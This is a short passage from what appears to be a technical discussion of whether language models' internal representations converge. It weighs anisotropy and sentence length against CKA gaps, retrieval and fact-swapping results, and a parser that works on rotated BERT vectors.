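These failures do not overturn the convergence results. Shuffling the sentences leaves each model's vectors unchanged, including any crowding, so anisotropy alone cannot produce the gap between 0.71 and 0.18. Anisotropy can hide what the gap consists of, because a single strong feature shared by translations, such as length, could account for much of it. The retrieval and fact-swapping results are harder to explain that way, since sentence length does not identify one translation among a thousand or make *Paris* more likely. Holmström and colleagues also tested no encoders and make no claim about them.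 For BERT-type models, the strongest evidence of convergence is still the English parser that could use rotated vectors from a separately trained BERT, a result that does not depend on CKA.
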